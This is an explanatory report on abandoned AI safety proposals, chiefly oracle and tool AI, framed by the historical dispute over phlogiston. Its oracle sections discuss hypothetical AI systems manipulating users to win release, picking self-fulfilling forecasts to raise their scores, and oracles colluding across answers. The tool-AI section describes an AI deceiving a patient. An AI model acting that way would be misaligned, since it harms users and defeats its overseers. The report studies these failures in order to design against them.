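# AI safety approaches that were set aside and the arguments for re-examining them

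## When a research idea is set aside without being refuted

Many early AI safety proposals predate the chatbots and coding assistants that now dominate the industry, and several have since lost most of their researchers. Defenders of these abandoned proposals say nobody ever showed them to be wrong. The field was right to move on from any that were refuted, but some of the others may deserve a second look.

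One proposal, an oracle, would only answer questions. Tool AI would inform or assist a person, who decides and acts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio now argues for Scientist AI, a predictor with no goals of its own, which is related to both. Impact measures penalise a system for changing the world more than its task requires. Quantilizers limit how hard a system optimises, and myopic training limits how far ahead it does so. In an assistance game, an AI system and a person share a goal that only the person knows. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents. The hopes of proving by machine that a system meets a safety requirement and of building AI from symbols and rules that people can read are older than most of these proposals.

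In this report, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward based on how well they turned out, and adjusts itself to earn more reward next time. The reward only stands in for what people want, so a program can score highly by doing something nobody wanted. A language model is a program that has learnt from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models that their developers have trained further, partly by reinforcement learning, to give useful answers. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what the people responsible for it intend. An approach counts as set aside if it has lost most of its researchers or funding, whatever the reason, and as refuted only if argument or experiment has shown that it cannot do what its supporters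 claimed.

Researchers disagree about which ideas have been refuted and which have only been set aside. A discussion thread on LessWrong, an online forum where many of them publish, began with the question of which alignment ideas researchers had "approximately" abandoned, followed by a list of six: impact measures, safe optimisers such as quantilizers, market making (a scheme for supervising a model through something like a prediction market), STEM AI (a system that knows science and engineering but little about people), microscope AI (learning from a model's insides without deploying it) and CIRL, the best-known form of the assistance game. One participant asked whether this meant "correctly abandoned" or only that people had stopped working on these ideas. The person who posted the list meant the latter.

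Historians and philosophers of science have argued over the same distinction for much longer. One of the cases they have studied most thoroughly is phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning materials give off.

### Phlogiston and oxygen

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl coined the word "phlogiston" from the Greek for "combustible". According to his theory, burning materials and rusting metals lose phlogiston. Rusted metal, which chemists called a calx, turns back into metal when heated with charcoal, and the theory held that this happens because the charcoal supplies the lost phlogiston. The English chemist Joseph Priestley used the same idea to explain why a fire in a closed vessel goes out before the fuel is gone. He thought the air could absorb only so much phlogiston. The theory also explained why metals are all shiny and ductile by saying that they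 are all rich in phlogiston.

According to Martin Kusch's *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (2015), Antoine-Laurent Lavoisier learnt early in 1772 that metals grow heavier when they turn to calx, which is odd if they are losing something. He burnt phosphorus and sulphur in an inverted glass over water and found that they gained weight while the volume of air in the glass shrank. He came to believe that a burning body takes something out of the air, which he named oxygen, meaning "acid-former". To explain the heat, he proposed caloric, a weightless fluid that keeps gases gaseous. In his view, when oxygen gas combines with a burning body, it releases its caloric, which we feel as heat.

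Lavoisier faced his hardest problem in 1783, when Priestley heated lead calx in hydrogen, then called "inflammable air". Metal formed as the gas was used up, and Priestley concluded that the calx had absorbed phlogiston. Lavoisier answered that the calx had given up oxygen, which had combined with the hydrogen to form water. He could say so because Henry Cavendish had recently made water by sparking the two gases together. According to *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution*, Lavoisier turned aggressive only after this, and in 1785 he declared phlogiston imaginary.

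Cavendish kept the phlogiston theory. He took water to be an element, hydrogen to be water with added phlogiston, and oxygen to be water with phlogiston removed. When the two gases combine, the excess and deficit of phlogiston cancel, leaving water. When a metal combines with oxygen, it loses phlogiston and gains water, which makes it heavier. Cavendish could therefore describe every gain of oxygen in Lavoisier's theory as a loss of phlogiston and a gain of water.

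### Chang's case for the losing theory

Later writers rarely judged the phlogiston theory favorably. The science writer Philip Ball quotes a popular author of 1930 who thought it had "nearly destroyed the progress of chemistry". In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* (2010), the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang objected that such verdicts count only one side's errors. He argued that showing the phlogiston theory got something wrong is no use unless one also asks what Lavoisier got wrong.

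Lavoisier got a good deal wrong. He thought the heat of a fire comes from caloric in oxygen gas, which implies that a fire needs oxygen gas. Gunpowder burns without any because its oxygen is locked in a solid, an objection raised by Claude-Louis Berthollet, later one of Lavoisier's closest allies. Burning carbon was also a problem, since the product is itself a gas and should have kept its caloric. Lavoisier was also wrong to think that oxygen is what makes acids acidic. He was so sure of this that his table of elements included a "muriatic radical", the substance he expected to remain once somebody had extracted the oxygen from muriatic (hydrochloric) acid. Hydrochloric acid contains no oxygen. Humphry Davy later argued that it contains only hydrogen and chlorine, and chemists gave up the oxygen theory of acids once they accepted his work.

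In 1784, Cavendish compared the phlogiston theory with Lavoisier's. He thought it would be very difficult to decide between them by experiment, and he stayed with phlogiston because it "explains all phenomena, at least as well as Mr. Lavoisier's". Chang doubts that anyone can improve on this judgment without an agreed way to add up successes and failures across many phenomena, and none exists.

He also disputes the textbook story that chemists converted suddenly and almost unanimously, and lists two dozen dissenters. Some, like Priestley, never gave up phlogiston. Others used oxygen to explain weight and phlogiston to explain what we would call energy. Still others, like Davy, grew up with Lavoisier's chemistry and then attacked it. As late as 1800, Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society, wrote to a colleague that the French system "already totters on its base".

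Chang attributes phlogiston's disappearance partly to campaigning. Lavoisier's circle reformed the language of chemistry, founded a journal and dominated the Paris Academy, and Chang thinks that scientific fashion is needed to explain how so fragile a theory spread so widely. But he doesn't claim that fashion settled the matter. The revolutionary government executed Lavoisier in 1794, his circle slowly dissolved, and chemists dismantled his theories of heat and acids, yet phlogiston did not regain much support. Chang attributes this to a slower change in how chemists thought about matter. They had come to see substances as assemblies of stable building blocks that could be tracked on a balance, and a principle that gives its properties to whatever it enters did not fit easily with that view.

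In a later book, *Is Water H2O?* (2012), Chang added that chemistry would have benefited from keeping the phlogiston theory alongside the oxygen theory. Modern chemists describe these reactions as transfers of electrons, and they explain the common properties of metals by free electrons. Phlogiston also accounted for some of what we now explain by chemical potential energy, which Lavoisier's weight-based system left out. Chang suggested that chemists might have begun studying energy and the electron sooner if they had kept phlogiston.

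This part of the argument has reached readers outside the history of science. *Lost in Innovation*, an essay on LessWrong, credits Chang's book and advises innovators to integrate what was known under the old theory before discarding it. It quotes the chemist Gilbert Lewis, who wrote in 1926 that phlogiston would never have fallen into disrepute if its defenders had only said that a burning body gives up its phlogiston and then combines with oxygen. Quite a few of them did say something close to that in the 1780s and 1790s, and their theory was abandoned anyway. The essay also treats the decades of lost progress as fact, though they are the most doubtful part of Chang's case.

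### What the critics say

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1993 that the evidence of the 1780s defeated phlogiston. His main example is Richard Kirwan, an Irish chemist who tried to save the theory by supposing that hydrogen and oxygen form water at some temperatures and "fixed air" (carbon dioxide) at others, and that a calx may contain either. But nobody could get fixed air out of a calx free of carbon impurities, and Kirwan conceded in 1791. Chang accepts that the evidence defeated Kirwan's version. He replies that Cavendish's version was better and was not refuted, because it never needed fixed air and avoided these complications. That seems right, and it matters for any claim that an idea has been refuted, because the evidence may refute only one version of it.

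Kusch objects more broadly, denying that there was a single phlogiston theory to keep. Stahl, the French chemists and the British students of gases meant different things by the word. Cavendish and Kirwan, the ablest of the later defenders, tied phlogiston to a gas that could be weighed, which makes it a poor precursor to the electron. Kusch also complains that Chang repeats the phlogistonists' own propaganda about a ruthless Lavoisier and a modest Priestley. Chang lists dissenters, but Kusch also counts supporters. In France, 45 authors had accepted the core of Lavoisier's system by 1789 and another 24 declared for it in the 1790s, while six held out. Three of the men on Chang's list had died by 1786. The list also treats Berthollet as undecided, although he wrote against phlogiston and helped to answer Kirwan.

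These figures are evidence against the view that chemists were divided for decades, at least in France. Elsewhere the change took longer. Klein (2014) estimates that Lavoisier's system took about twenty years from 1789 to be accepted. In the same article, *A Revolution that never happened*, she argues that Lavoisier and the phlogistonists shared a view of chemical substances that chemists had established decades before the 1770s. If she is right, the building-block view can hardly explain why one side won.

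Kusch's main argument is that even if the experiments alone did not settle the matter, chemists still had good reasons to trust one party's results over the other's. He takes an example from the historian Karl Hufbauer's work on Germany. German phlogistonists claimed in 1790 and 1791 that freshly made mercury calx gives off no oxygen when heated, and that Lavoisier had used a sample that had absorbed water from the air. After their opponents repeatedly found oxygen, the phlogistonists asked for a two-stage test that would first drive off all the water and then heat the calx. If oxygen still appeared, they could say that the first stage had been done badly. Sociologists call this an experimenters' regress, because the parties cannot agree on the result until they agree on who did the experiment properly, and vice versa.

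Sigismund Friedrich Hermbstädt broke the deadlock in 1793. He used some calx that his opponents had sent him, offered them his own in return, and worked in front of more than a dozen witnesses. He showed that the gas weighed as much as the calx had lost. Resistance weakened within months. Kusch reads the episode as entirely social, but it was also a test whose terms the losing side had largely chosen, so a change of allegiance can be both social and well founded. Kusch grants that the experiments were ambiguous only for the sake of argument, so he and Chang are not really disputing whether a chemist in 1790 could reasonably have stayed with phlogiston.

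Jonathon Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, thinks that a chemist could reasonably have either kept phlogiston or dropped it, since rationality sometimes permits more than one choice and requires neither. He is much less hopeful than Chang about the benefits of keeping it. Several leading phlogistonists had identified phlogiston with hydrogen, and this view was fairly well entrenched by the early nineteenth century. Chemists who kept phlogiston would therefore probably have been using another name for hydrogen, and the advances that Chang imagines would have been unlikely. This is the most persuasive objection to Chang's 2012 book because it addresses what the surviving theory would actually have been.

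In *The Tory Interpretation of History*, the historian Michael Gordin (2014) objects that to say phlogiston might have led to the electron sooner is to judge it by our physics. He adds that chemists who worked on phlogiston would not have been working on something else, so perhaps the idea of entropy would have come later, or spectral analysis never. Chang (2020), in *Presentist History for Pluralist Science*, replies that he judges from his own present, which need not be that of orthodox scientists, and that he can discard a large part of current science and still have a basis for judgment. He concedes that most of history's losers do not deserve revival. His reply more or less answers the objection about standards, but it does not address the other work that might have been delayed or lost.

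Thomas Kuhn, the historian who made the word "paradigm" famous, held that a scientific revolution brings progress when the new framework solves more problems than the old one ever did. Chang asks in the same article how anyone can know this if people stopped improving the old framework when the new one arrived. There is no way to find out for eighteenth-century chemistry, but the question is easier to answer for an AI safety proposal from ten or twenty years ago, because researchers can still go back and develop it.

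### Five reasons for leaving an approach

The chemists' dispute suggests five reasons why researchers may set aside an approach. These are working categories made for this report, and neither Chang nor his critics sort cases this way.

| Reason | In the phlogiston case | What would justify another look |
|---|---|---|
| It was refuted | Pure calxes gave no fixed air, which sank Kirwan's version | The refutation reaches one version and misses another |
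| It met a practical obstacle | Priestley never obtained stable results when he tried to weigh what went into and came out of a reaction | The obstacle has gone |
| A rival did better | Lavoisier brought weights, names and composition into one system | The rival has run into trouble, or the comparison covered only its strong points |
| It lost people or money | Lavoisier's circle held the journal and the Academy, and German chemists all but ostracised the last holdouts | The loss came before anyone had tested the idea properly |
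| It was absorbed | Some chemists kept phlogiston for questions of energy, and a nineteenth-century chemist identified it with potential energy | Something useful dropped out on the way |

Replies in the LessWrong thread fit these headings fairly well. One commenter called CIRL basically the right idea but said it was hard to make robust to its designers' specification errors, which is a practical obstacle. Another argued that developers had accidentally reinvented quantilizers when they added the KL penalty, which keeps a language model's outputs close to those of a reference model during training. If that is right, quantilizers were absorbed into later work. Another commenter said microscope AI didn't belong on the list. These are the opinions of a few forum users, and each needs checking against the technical record.

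The phlogiston theory has an entry in every row, so more than one reason can apply to the same idea. This makes it hard to show that fashion or funding caused an idea to be set aside. Researchers and funders also leave ideas that have failed, so a drop in the number of researchers doesn't show why they left. Anyone who blames fashion has to show that the idea was still workable when researchers left and that no rival idea had given them a good reason to leave.

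## Oracles: AI systems that only answer questions

Researchers have regularly suggested making a superintelligent AI safe by allowing it only to answer questions. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was the first to call such a system an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the idea at length. The three worried that a system much more intelligent than people could direct the future according to flawed goals, and wrote that preventing this in general had proven harder than expected. Making an oracle safe was a narrower problem, but they found it difficult too.

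An agent with a slightly wrong goal can act on it directly, but an oracle can affect the world only through the person who asked the question, who can check the answer or ignore it. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) also mentions that people might be able to use an oracle before they have worked out how to give an AI good values, and that it could then help them design safe agents.

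Engineers could keep an oracle away from networks and machinery, but people would still read its answers, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought could themselves be dangerous. An advanced oracle could offer its users a world without poverty or disease, find the argument most likely to persuade each of them, and exploit their rivalries until somebody gave it more power. Researchers have suggested making manipulation harder by allowing only yes-or-no answers, or by resetting the system after each question so that it cannot persuade a user gradually. Whether an oracle has any incentive to manipulate people depends on what it is rewarded for.

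### Forecasts that make themselves true

The obvious way to reward an oracle is for accuracy. Statisticians reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their highest expected score when they report what they believe. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this guarantee assumes the forecast doesn't influence the event. Public forecasts often do. For instance, a forecast of high inflation may lead people to buy goods early, which pushes prices up.

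*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses fictional companies to show how a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 if nobody published a forecast. Once a forecast is published, investors and customers respond to it, and the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A forecast of 6 produces a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so it is too low. A forecast of 7.8 is also too low, because it raises the profit to 8.88. The only forecast that comes true is 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

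A common scoring rule is minus the squared error. Under this rule, publishing 6 scores −3.24 and publishing 10.5 scores 0, the maximum. An oracle that maximises its score would therefore publish 10.5 and raise the company's profit by 75%, although nobody asked it to raise profit.

The forecast of 10.5 is at least true once people have read it. The trouble is worse when several forecasts would come true, because the scoring rule then gives the oracle a reason to choose between them. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a run on a bank, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes a probability p, the true probability becomes

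p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9).

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run would all come true. Suppose the AI's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever then happened. Its expected score is −0.33 at both 10% and 90%, and −0.67 at 60%. The two forecasts that leave less doubt about the outcome therefore score higher, and they score equally even though one means a fairly safe bank and the other a probable run.

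The formula gives the highest expected score to a forecast of about 97%, which makes a run about 94% likely. This forecast scores better than any of the three honest ones, so the AI does best by exaggerating slightly and causing a crisis that is easy to predict.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed the worst about the oracle's abilities. In their model, at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward would always give that answer. They proposed two designs that remove the incentive or the opportunity. The first, the counterfactual oracle, works as follows:

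1. Somebody asks about a quantity F that an automatic system can measure later, such as a company's profit. The oracle gives an answer, o.
2. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, the system erases the answer before anyone can read it.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. The automatic system waits until it can measure F and gives the oracle a score for accuracy.

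The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where S is a proper scoring rule and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Anything the answer does to its readers happens when I is 0, so it cannot add to the reward. The oracle gets its highest expected reward by reporting the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer.

For the company, that value is 6. The table compares three possible forecasts.

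| Forecast | Profit if people read it | Error if people read it | Profit after an erasure | Error after an erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |

An ordinary accuracy score depends on the third column, so it favours 10.5. The counterfactual oracle's reward depends only on the last column. If erasures happen 1% of the time, a forecast of 10.5 has an expected reward of 0.01 × −20.25, or about −0.2, while a forecast of 6 has an expected reward of 0.

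Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the reward formula with a small neural network and 26 companies whose profits without a forecast ranged from 0 to 25. The network learnt only from erased answers, and its error fell to zero on these but not on the answers that people read. The formula worked as intended in this very simple setting, but the network was far too simple to attempt manipulation.

The remaining error matters to somebody who wants to know what the company will actually earn, because they get 6 when the right answer is 7.8. The design suits questions where publishing the answer has little effect on the outcome, or where people want to know what would happen if they did not have the answer. It is much less useful when the answer is meant to guide what people do next.

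The automatic system must also be able to check the answer without anyone reading it. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, someone must try the treatment after an erasure, or the system has nothing to score the answer against. The system must resist manipulation too. The oracle learns only from erasures, so with a 1% erasure rate it learns from about one question in a hundred.

The design can fail if the first oracle's answer is erased and its users then put the same question to a second oracle. If the first oracle can predict this, its best answer is a forecast for a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. That brings back the influence that the erasure was supposed to remove. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that nobody should repeat a question after an erasure. This condition would be hard to meet with a commercial chatbot, since many copies of it answer similar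 questions at once.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Their other design lets people read every answer but restricts what the answers can be. The designers draw up a list of allowed answers, leaving out any they think could lead to the oracle's release. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". For longer answers, they might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only messages shorter than that.

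The oracle picks an answer from the list, people act on it, and the oracle receives a reward based on what happens. Suppose the question is which company's shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. With 26 companies, choosing the best performer earns 1, the third best earns 0.92 and the worst earns 0.

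This design does not prevent self-fulfilling answers. If investors buy whichever shares the oracle names, it can earn a high reward by naming a company that would otherwise have done badly. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had said nothing. The rule is sensible, but people may not know in advance which questions satisfy it.

The low-bandwidth oracle can handle some questions that have no obvious test. For example, people who ask which research project to fund can't judge the advice from that project's outcome alone, but they could also fund a project chosen at random and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. This judgment can be entirely subjective.

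Each answer must be a separate episode, so that the oracle's reward depends only on the current question. If the reward covers a series of questions, the oracle could give answers that are individually harmless but dangerous in combination. The same can happen with two oracles. Suppose designers consider messages of up to 5 bits safe but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

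### Why interest faded

The later papers on self-fulfilling forecasts do not refute either design. Interest seems to have declined mostly because the designs work only for measurable questions, asked one at a time, when there is time to wait for the result. Much of what people would want from a superintelligent adviser doesn't fit those conditions.

Sarma and Hay wrote in 2017 that researchers had done very little work to translate the analysis of oracles into the terms of modern AI. They thought the question-answering systems then available, such as IBM's Watson and Wolfram Alpha, were too different from one another to serve as models of an oracle. They suggested starting with mathematical software, where researchers could at least check the answers rigorously.

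Another doubt was whether oracles are a distinct kind of system. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* compared them with genies, which carry out one command at a time, and sovereigns, which pursue long-term aims on their own. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a summary of that discussion, each could more or less emulate the others. An oracle that gives detailed instructions to someone who always follows them is not very different from an agent. But this only shows that an oracle can be as powerful as an agent, and the person following the instructions still has a chance to stop.

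Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* describes another objection, that an oracle cannot be free of goals because picking out correct beliefs from many incorrect ones is itself optimisation. This objection is weakened by the fact that a system can select accurate beliefs without selecting answers for their effects on the world. The counterfactual oracle was an attempt to design such a system. Commercial demand for agents gave developers another reason to pursue other designs.

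### Later attempts to remove the incentive

Some researchers continued to work on the problem, often without building an oracle. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) extended the use of imagined worlds to agents. The AI builds a model of a world that differs from the real one in a way its designers specify. It finds the action that would work best in that imagined world, then performs the same action in the real one. If interfering with an off switch brings no benefit in the imagined world, the agent has no reason to plan it. Holtman used the method to design an emergency stop button, a terminal through which people can correct an agent's reward function, and a counterfactual oracle.

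Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle needs real erasures, whereas Holtman's agents need a world model that designers can alter in exactly the right place. Such an alteration would be hard to make in a language model, because its developers did not write its world model and can't simply edit one part of it.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) examined whether a better scoring rule would be enough for forecasts of events that either happen or do not. In one model, the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. Suppose an event starts with a 70% chance of happening and the probability moves a fifth of the way. Under a squared-error rule, the best forecast is about 77%, although publishing it raises the true probability only to about 71%. Chan proved that no strictly proper scoring rule makes the honest forecast best in this model unless the original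 probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

Chan's remedy was to pay forecasters a fixed amount and penalise them if an audit finds that they misreported. This could work for a person with a salary and written records, but Chan admitted that it was unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. An auditor also may not know the true probability.

Oesterheld and colleagues obtained a more general result. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once it is published, as 10.5 does for the company. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never honest. For yes-or-no questions, they found scoring rules that bring the highest-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honesty, provided there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. But the rewards become very uneven. They compare this to paying a human expert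 millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can bring the forecast arbitrarily close to honesty.

They had more success by changing how the system learns. At each step, the training process treats the last outcome as fixed and moves the forecast towards it. The company forecast goes from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88, and eventually settles at 10.5. In the bank example, a forecast that starts below 60% settles at 10% and one that starts above 60% settles at 90%. The system ends up with an honest forecast and never chooses between outcomes to improve its score. But it can still settle on the bank run, depending on where it starts.

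*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) addresses the case where people ask an oracle what would happen under each action and then choose one. Suppose the first action has a 50% chance of a good result and the second has a 25% chance. The second is the worse choice, but its result is easier to predict. If the oracle reports both chances honestly, people choose the first action, and the oracle's expected score under the logarithmic rule is −0.69. If it claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, people choose the second, and the oracle's expected score rises to −0.56.

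Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors and give each one its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. A predictor then gains nothing by steering people towards a more predictable action, because that raises every predictor's score equally. In the example, people would believe the more favourable forecast for each action. If both predictors falsely give the first action a 20% chance, either can gain about 0.22 by giving the true chance instead. People then choose the better action, and the other predictor loses the same amount.

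The main proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, but real predictors would not. In toy experiments, models trained with this score did not learn to manipulate outcomes, and the same training removed manipulation that models had already learnt. This is promising evidence for the mechanism, though a toy environment cannot show how well it would work with a system that advises people.

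### Language models as predictors

Language models gave the oracle proposal a new form. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue that we can understand a large language model as a predictor of the world. Users would condition the model by giving it a context that makes a desirable output the most likely continuation. For example, a user who wants a good proof might supply the opening of a paper by an excellent mathematician. The aim was to find out how people could use such models safely without first working out how to get a model to reveal what it knows.

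The counterfactual oracle always predicts a world in which nobody reads its answer, whereas conditioning lets the user choose the world. Conditioning is more flexible, but the user may not know what the choice implies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* identifies the main danger as a model predicting another AI system's output without anyone realising. If a user asks for a research paper from a future year, the most likely author may be an AI, possibly a dangerous one. An accurate prediction would then reproduce what that AI would have written. Bengio's Scientist AI is a more recent attempt to build a safe predictor.

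In their basic training, language models learn under the logarithmic scoring rule to predict text that already exists, so their predictions can't change it. Hudson lists several ways they could still come to make self-fulfilling forecasts. A model might search through possible predictions and choose the one with the highest expected score. Developers or customers might favour models whose forecasts come true, including models whose forecasts help to cause the outcomes they predict. Or a model that learnt to score well on historical data might keep pursuing a high score after release, when its forecasts do affect events.

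Several studies from 2025 tested how accurately language models forecast, rather than whether their forecasts influence events. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compared their accuracy with that of human experts. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes a method for improving accuracy. A model generated several lines of reasoning and forecasts for questions from the prediction market Polymarket, then learnt from the outcomes. The events were over before the model made its forecasts, so it could not have influenced them.

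*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may copy human forecasts it finds in its training data or through a search, which makes comparing its accuracy with that of human forecasters circular. It suggests measuring how much a model adds to what the human crowd already knows. That would test forecasting skill better, but it would not show whether a model would choose a forecast for its effect on the outcome. To find that out, researchers would have to give the forecasts to people, or to programs standing in for them, who then act on them.

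## Tool AI and the pressure to build agents

Tool AI is a broader category than oracle AI. A tool may search, plan, draft or design as well as answer questions, as long as a person decides what to do with the result. The best-known case for tool AI is in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). In it, Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a small research group that hoped to make superintelligent AI safe.

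The institute expected such an AI to pursue its goal so effectively that nobody could stop it, so it wanted a theory of "Friendly" goals, ones compatible with what people want, before anyone built the AI. Karnofsky thought relying on such a theory was a very bad bet. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked it, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He thought tools would be safer than agents, even agents built on the best theory anyone could reasonably hope for.

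### A superintelligent map service

Karnofsky's example of a tool AI was Google Maps. The program calculates several routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Tricking the user would serve no purpose, because the program isn't designed to get the user to drive anywhere.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action, A, would most increase some quantity, P, according to the data they have. An agent then carries out A, while a tool shows the user A, its probable consequences and other actions that would also score well. Nearly all existing software kept the calculation separate from the action, so he expected that programmers could make even a very advanced AI stop after displaying its results.

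He distinguished this from an oracle, which researchers at the time usually imagined as an agent shut in a box or one whose goal was to answer helpfully. Whether either kind of oracle can be trusted depends on what its goal rewards, as with the self-fulfilling forecasts in the previous section. Karnofsky's tool has no goal, so while it might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception.

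He also answered the objection that a tool would need to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. He replied that it could work from a fixed set of data and recommend that people collect more. Another objection was that an AI able to improve itself would inevitably become an agent. He thought people could run the improvement process for a set number of rounds and get a better tool at the end.

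### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied the same year. He argued that tool AI was much harder to make safe than it sounded and that its builders would need the same skills as those who built a Friendly agent, though he did not claim that it was the wrong approach.

His technical objection began with how a program calculates. It cannot score every possible action, so it has to search selectively, and what it finds depends on how it searches. Proving that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's cube from any position took about thirty years of mathematics and computing. A system that could solve harder problems than that would need to do original research and write new programs, which is much more than ranking routes on a map.

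Yudkowsky also thought that displaying the result would be hard. If a chess computer recommends a move and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people may not be able to check that it works. The designers could require an explanation that people understand, but the AI would then need a rule for choosing among explanations.

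He borrowed an example from a LessWrong commenter to show how such a rule could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient believes this and commits suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the prediction came true. Rewarding the AI for good outcomes instead of accurate predictions would not solve the problem, because the AI could then tell patients falsehoods that lead them to do what it considers best.

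In the discussion that followed, Karnofsky pointed out that programmers had often found ways to make unfamiliar calculations understandable. Google Maps does not plan a route as a person would, yet people can use it. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain. He thought a better comparison was the program that won a million-dollar prize for predicting how Netflix customers would rate films. It combined 107 algorithms, and it was much harder to work out why it made any one prediction.

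Language models have supported part of each argument. Karnofsky was right that calculation and action can remain separate, since the same model can write a command for a person to read or pass it to software that runs it. But unlike Google Maps, a language model scores options in a way that nobody programmed. When a user asks for its reasons, the model produces more text, which may not describe how it reached the answer. Yudkowsky's reply therefore weakens Karnofsky's claim that tools would be transparent, but it doesn't refute the claim that a person who must approve each action has a chance to prevent harm.

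### Gwern's economic argument

A tool AI might itself recommend becoming an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short LessWrong post, describes a tool that is asked for the best plan its owner has the resources to carry out. The AI itself is one of the most useful of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern argued more broadly that people would choose agents over tools for economic reasons and that agents would also be more intelligent.

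The economic argument for building agents is that people slow an AI down. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to do a piece of work and a person takes one hour to check it. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, the total falls from ten hours to 1.9, and checking takes more than half of that time. However fast the AI becomes, the job still takes at least an hour. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, where a company whose staff approved every trade would lose to one that let its software trade alone.

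People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a player and a chess program compete as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

This part of the argument has held up well. Within weeks of OpenAI offering outside developers access to its language models in June 2020, somebody had connected one to a command line and tried to make it act by itself. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who opposes the trend, writes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that large companies were putting vast resources into autonomy and had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". Companies now sell coding agents that edit files, run programs and correct their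 own mistakes. Many still ask for permission before a risky step, but Gwern expected people to check less carefully as they came to trust a system, and a person who approves everything without reading it provides little protection.

Gwern acknowledged that law and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents. The economic argument predicts what companies will do if nobody stops them. It gives no reason to think that agents are safe or that governments should allow them.

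### Does agency make a system more intelligent?

Gwern also argues that a system learns more if it can choose what to study, how long to think and which experiment to try. Suppose a program has to find the point on a line where one category ends and another begins, to within a thousandth of the line's length. It needs roughly 1,000 examples if their positions are random, but ten are enough if it can choose the positions, because each example can then halve the remaining interval. Gwern cites theoretical results showing gains of this kind on toy problems.

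AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a more practical example. It first learnt to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as strong as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, because self-play let it explore positions that no human game had reached.

Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can choose to only report its conclusions, so it can do whatever a tool can. The proof assumes, as Gwern acknowledges, that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also ignores the cost of training and the harm that a mistaken action might do.

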